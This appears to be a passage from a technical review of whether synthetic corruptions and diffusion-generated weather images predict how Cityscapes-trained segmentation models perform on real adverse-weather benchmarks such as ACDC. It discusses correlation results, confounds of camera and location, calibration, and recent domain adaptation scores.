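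*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, from the same group, repeats the claim that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real shifts. It is much broader, with 2,052 evaluations over four datasets, but it does not independently confirm the claim, because Agnihotri and colleagues ran their models with the SemSegBench software. It adds information about possible common causes. In its main charts, which use ADE20K rather than street scenes, clean accuracy shows some correlation with a model's worst score under corruption. Models with transformer backbones are also significantly more robust than those with convolutional ones.

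The second finding matters because Agnihotri and colleagues mixed both types of model. If transformers do better both on corrupted images and in real weather, synthetic and real-weather scores will correlate across a mixed group, even if the synthetic scores don't separate good transformers from mediocre ones. An engineer in 2026 is more likely to choose between two transformers than between a transformer and a UNet.

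### Generated weather

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation: Can We Use Synthetic Data?*, by Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, includes clean accuracy as a competing predictor. They tested 40 public models trained only on Cityscapes on street scenes generated by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. (The 2023 calibration study with the same main title is a separate work.)

They trained ControlNet, an add-on to Stable Diffusion, on Cityscapes so that the model would follow a label map as well as a text. They then gave the model the label maps of Cityscapes validation images and a caption ending in "in fog", "in snow" or another condition. Unlike an ordinary corruption, this produces a new picture, with roads and pedestrians where the label map places them. The procedure needs no photographs of bad weather, and about 500 generated images were enough for stable correlations.

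For real fog, Loiseau and colleagues report how well five kinds of test image predict the models' ACDC scores.

| Test images | Correlation with real fog |
|---|---|
| Fog from the common corruptions | 0.70 |
| Fog generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 |
| Clean Cityscapes images | 0.78 |
| Fog simulated from depth | 0.82 |
| Fog generated by SDXL, a larger version | 0.89 |

Scores on images without fog predicted how these 40 models ranked in real fog slightly better than scores on the standard fog corruption did. Scores on fog simulated from depth, using the method behind Foggy Cityscapes, predicted the ranking better than both. We would expect this if it matters that distant objects fade first.

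The neighbouring rows are too close for a firm ranking. With 40 independent models, the interval around 0.78 would run from 0.62 to 0.88. Sampling error may also partly explain why standard fog reached 0.70 here but only 0.349 in the other study, since the two used different, partly overlapping sets of models.

Scores on clean images predicted night scores much less well. Scores on night scenes generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on ACDC's night images, more than double the correlation for clean Cityscapes. The same generator reached 0.86 for rain and 0.85 for snow. Synthetic images can therefore add information about a model, and they seem to add most where conditions differ most from a clear day.

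The correlations are weaker for single classes. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correlation in fog was 0.83 for trucks and 0.73 for cars, but 0.56 for people and 0.27 for riders. Scores on generated foggy streets therefore predict a model's overall mIoU fairly well, but not how well it segments riders.

Generated images also have a problem with labels. Loiseau and colleagues assume that each image still matches the label map it was generated from, but acknowledge that this is questionable when snow covers part of the scene. They suggest ACDC's masks as a model for future work but do not use such masks in their own test.

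### The right order at the wrong level

A correlation does not depend on how high the scores are. If three models score 70, 60 and 50 percent on synthetic images and 45, 35 and 25 percent on real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though each synthetic score overestimates the real one by 25 points.

Published scores for DeepLabv3+ show how far scores on synthetic corruptions can be from scores in real weather. The synthetic scores come from Kamann and Rother's test of the Xception-71 version, averaged over all five severity levels. The real-weather scores come from Sakaridis and colleagues, who tested a Cityscapes-trained DeepLabv3+ on ACDC. The two versions may have different backbones, so small differences between the synthetic and real-weather scores would mean little.

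| Conditions | Corrupted Cityscapes | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 64.1 | 45.7 |
| Snow | 18.8 | 42.0 |
| Brightness / night | 68.0 | 25.0 |

Synthetic fog lowers scores a little and synthetic snow lowers them a lot, but scores in real fog and real snow are less than 4 points apart. Synthetic snow gave the best correlation of any single corruption in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, yet here the synthetic snow score differs from the real one by 23 points. Synthetic snow may help someone choose between models for a snowy city, but it can't be used to judge whether the chosen model is good enough to use there.

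### Masks and confidence

Agnihotri and colleagues never mention ACDC's invalid masks. They score the class labels by mIoU, mean class accuracy and pixel accuracy, so they presumably count invalid pixels too. Because ACDC's validation masks are public, they could score valid and invalid pixels separately without running any new models on the corrupted images. If the correlation rose when only valid pixels counted, the invalid ones would have been obscuring a real relationship. If it fell, part of the agreement would have come from the models' predictions in regions that people can't make out.

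The study also doesn't measure model confidence, and a correlation between mIoU scores can't reveal it, because mIoU doesn't depend on the confidence of the predicted labels.

Loiseau and colleagues tested whether generated images can help calibrate a network's confidence. They used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, changing its confidence but not the predicted class. They chose the constants using generated images and measured calibration error on real ones. In each of the four ACDC conditions, the error fell for at least 90 percent of the 40 models. Tuning on real images worked better.

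This suggests that synthetic weather can help correct overconfidence. But better calibration doesn't show that confidence falls in regions where people can't see the scene, which has to be tested with a mask of those regions.

### What else changes between Cityscapes and ACDC

Both studies use ACDC as the real-weather benchmark that synthetic scores should predict. ACDC shows real weather, but it was recorded in Switzerland with a different camera from Cityscapes, and its weather is unusually severe by design. It also includes highways and countryside, and Sakaridis and colleagues chose its images for complexity and variety. A drop in mIoU from Cityscapes to ACDC combines the effects of all these differences.

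In 2021, networks scored much lower on ACDC than on Cityscapes. HRNet scored 80.4 percent on Cityscapes and 35.3 percent on ACDC. DeepLabv2, an older network, did better on ACDC, with 38.0 percent, even though its clean accuracy was lower, at 65.1 percent on the Cityscapes validation images according to Sakaridis and colleagues.

After both networks were trained on ACDC's labelled images, HRNet again outscored DeepLabv2, 75.0 percent to 55.3. HRNet gained almost 40 points on the same test images, so lost information can't explain most of its earlier failure. Sakaridis and colleagues suspected that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes. When they trained it on both datasets together, it scored 81.2 percent on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC.

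Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of weather from the effects of place and camera. They trained DeepLabv3+ on one ACDC condition at a time, with 400 images each, and tested every version on all four conditions. For each test condition, the table compares the Cityscapes-trained network with the version trained on that condition and the best version trained on a different one.

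| Tested on | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on another ACDC condition | Trained on the same condition | Gap closed by the other condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 65.2 (rain) | 68.7 | 85% |
| Night | 25.0 | 46.0 (rain) | 59.2 | 61% |
| Rain | 50.0 | 69.3 (snow) | 73.5 | 82% |
| Snow | 42.0 | 63.5 (rain) | 70.5 | 75% |

A network trained on rainy images came within 3.5 points of the fog specialist, so most of the apparent weakness in fog went away without any foggy training images. Some of the gain may still be due to weather, because rain and fog share features such as grey light and low contrast. The rest must come from learning the Swiss streets, the camera and the way annotators drew the labels. Darkness is the most distinct condition, with well over a third of the gap remaining until a network trains on night images.

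If ACDC scores depend heavily on how a model copes with an unfamiliar camera and country, scores on a synthetic test can correlate with them because both measure general adaptability, even if the synthetic snow doesn't resemble real snow. That would also fit the result for frost and real fog.

Scores for later networks drop less. Brödermann and colleagues report that Mask2Former, trained on Cityscapes alone, scores 83.7 percent on Cityscapes, 65.7 on ACDC and 58.9 on MUSES. MUSES is harder than ACDC even though it includes clear daytime scenes, perhaps partly because more of its images show night. The shares of difficult pixels given earlier imply that about 40 percent do, compared with a quarter in ACDC.

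### A fairer comparison in real weather

The best control for place and camera is a photograph of the same street in good weather. ACDC has always included one for every bad-weather image, but these photographs were unlabeled at first. In a later version of the paper, Sakaridis and colleagues report labels for 1,503 of these normal-condition images, so researchers can now score a model on the same streets in good and bad weather.

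*Condition-Invariant Semantic Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2023) introduces CISS, a form of unsupervised domain adaptation, which means the network trains on labelled Cityscapes images and on unlabelled images of the kind it will face. CISS scored 69.6 percent on ACDC's bad-weather test images. The method's code page, *A novel unsupervised domain adaptation method for semantic segmentation models*, also gives a score of 78.1 percent on the normal-condition test images.

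The 8.5-point gap is far smaller than the drops from Cityscapes to ACDC, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weather either. The two scores come from different models, each adapted using unlabelled images of the conditions it was tested in. Traffic also changed between drives, and the camera was behind the windshield in fog, rain and snow but in front of it in good weather.

A better experiment would score one unchanged Cityscapes-trained model on both photographs of each pair. The drop from Cityscapes to ACDC's normal images would show the effect of place, camera and choice of scenes, and the further drop to the bad-weather images would show the effect of the weather. Bruggemann and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, made this comparison by eye. A Cityscapes-trained SegFormer was more accurate overall on the normal-condition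 images they show, but they give no scores for this comparison.

### How well one real night predicts another

Scores also differ between real test sets, which makes the shortcomings of synthetic tests look less serious. *Condition-Invariant Semantic Segmentation* tested a version of CISS adapted to Dark Zurich on two sets of night images that the model had never seen. The model scored 62.1 percent on ACDC's night images, which come from the same region as Dark Zurich, and 41.8 percent on 87 night images from BDD100K, which come from North America.

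Both tests use night images, so darkness alone can't explain the 20-point difference between them. Part of the difference comes from averaging IoU across classes. On the American images, CISS has an IoU of 0 for trains and motorcycles, and almost every other method also scores 0 on both. Without these two classes, the gap shrinks to about 15 points. CISS segmented people better on the American images, with an IoU of 71.3 percent against 66.4 percent in the other test.

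The ranking of methods changes too. MIC, another adaptation method, beats its predecessor HRDA by 4.6 points on ACDC's night images but trails it by 0.6 points on the American ones. Across the seven methods tested on both sets, the correlation between the two mIoU scores is 0.70. The sample is very small, and all seven methods had adapted to Zurich. Still, the result suggests that a correlation of about 0.76 between synthetic and real scores may not be far below the correlation between scores on two real datasets.

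### ACDC scores in 2025 and 2026

The networks in the ACDC paper are now mainly of historical interest. Among methods that adapt with unlabelled ACDC images, the best score is 75.7 percent, from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *ICM*, up from a previous best of 73.8. That is slightly higher than HRNet scored in 2021 with ACDC's labels. The new method copies patches that the network recognises easily over harder patches of the same class, such as one part of a road over another, and trains the network to give the same answer as before the copying.

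The gain does not extend to every class. ICM reaches 60.4 percent for riders, compared with 50.2 for the previous best method, but 77.4 percent for sky, compared with 95.6. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that ICM works less well in severe darkness, where sky and trees are hard to tell apart.

SoMA and Rein score higher, at 78.8 and 77.6 percent, on HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Adaptation On Cityscapes To Acdc*. Both are methods for domain generalisation, which aims to make models work in conditions they were not trained for. Like ICM, which uses DINOv3, they build on large pre-trained vision models. The pre-training images include some bad weather, though much less than good weather, so a network described as "trained only on Cityscapes" may already have been pre-trained on images of snow.

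Neither correlation study included models of this kind. The newest network that Agnihotri and colleagues tested dates from April 2023, and none of the 40 models in the study by Loiseau and colleagues uses a DINO backbone. Both studies also computed their correlations across models that range from weak to strong, which makes prediction easier. At a correlation of 0.76, the standard deviation of the prediction errors is about 65 percent of the standard deviation of the scores being predicted. If the models' ACDC scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions would typically miss by 6 or 7 points, about twice the gap between ICM and SoMA.
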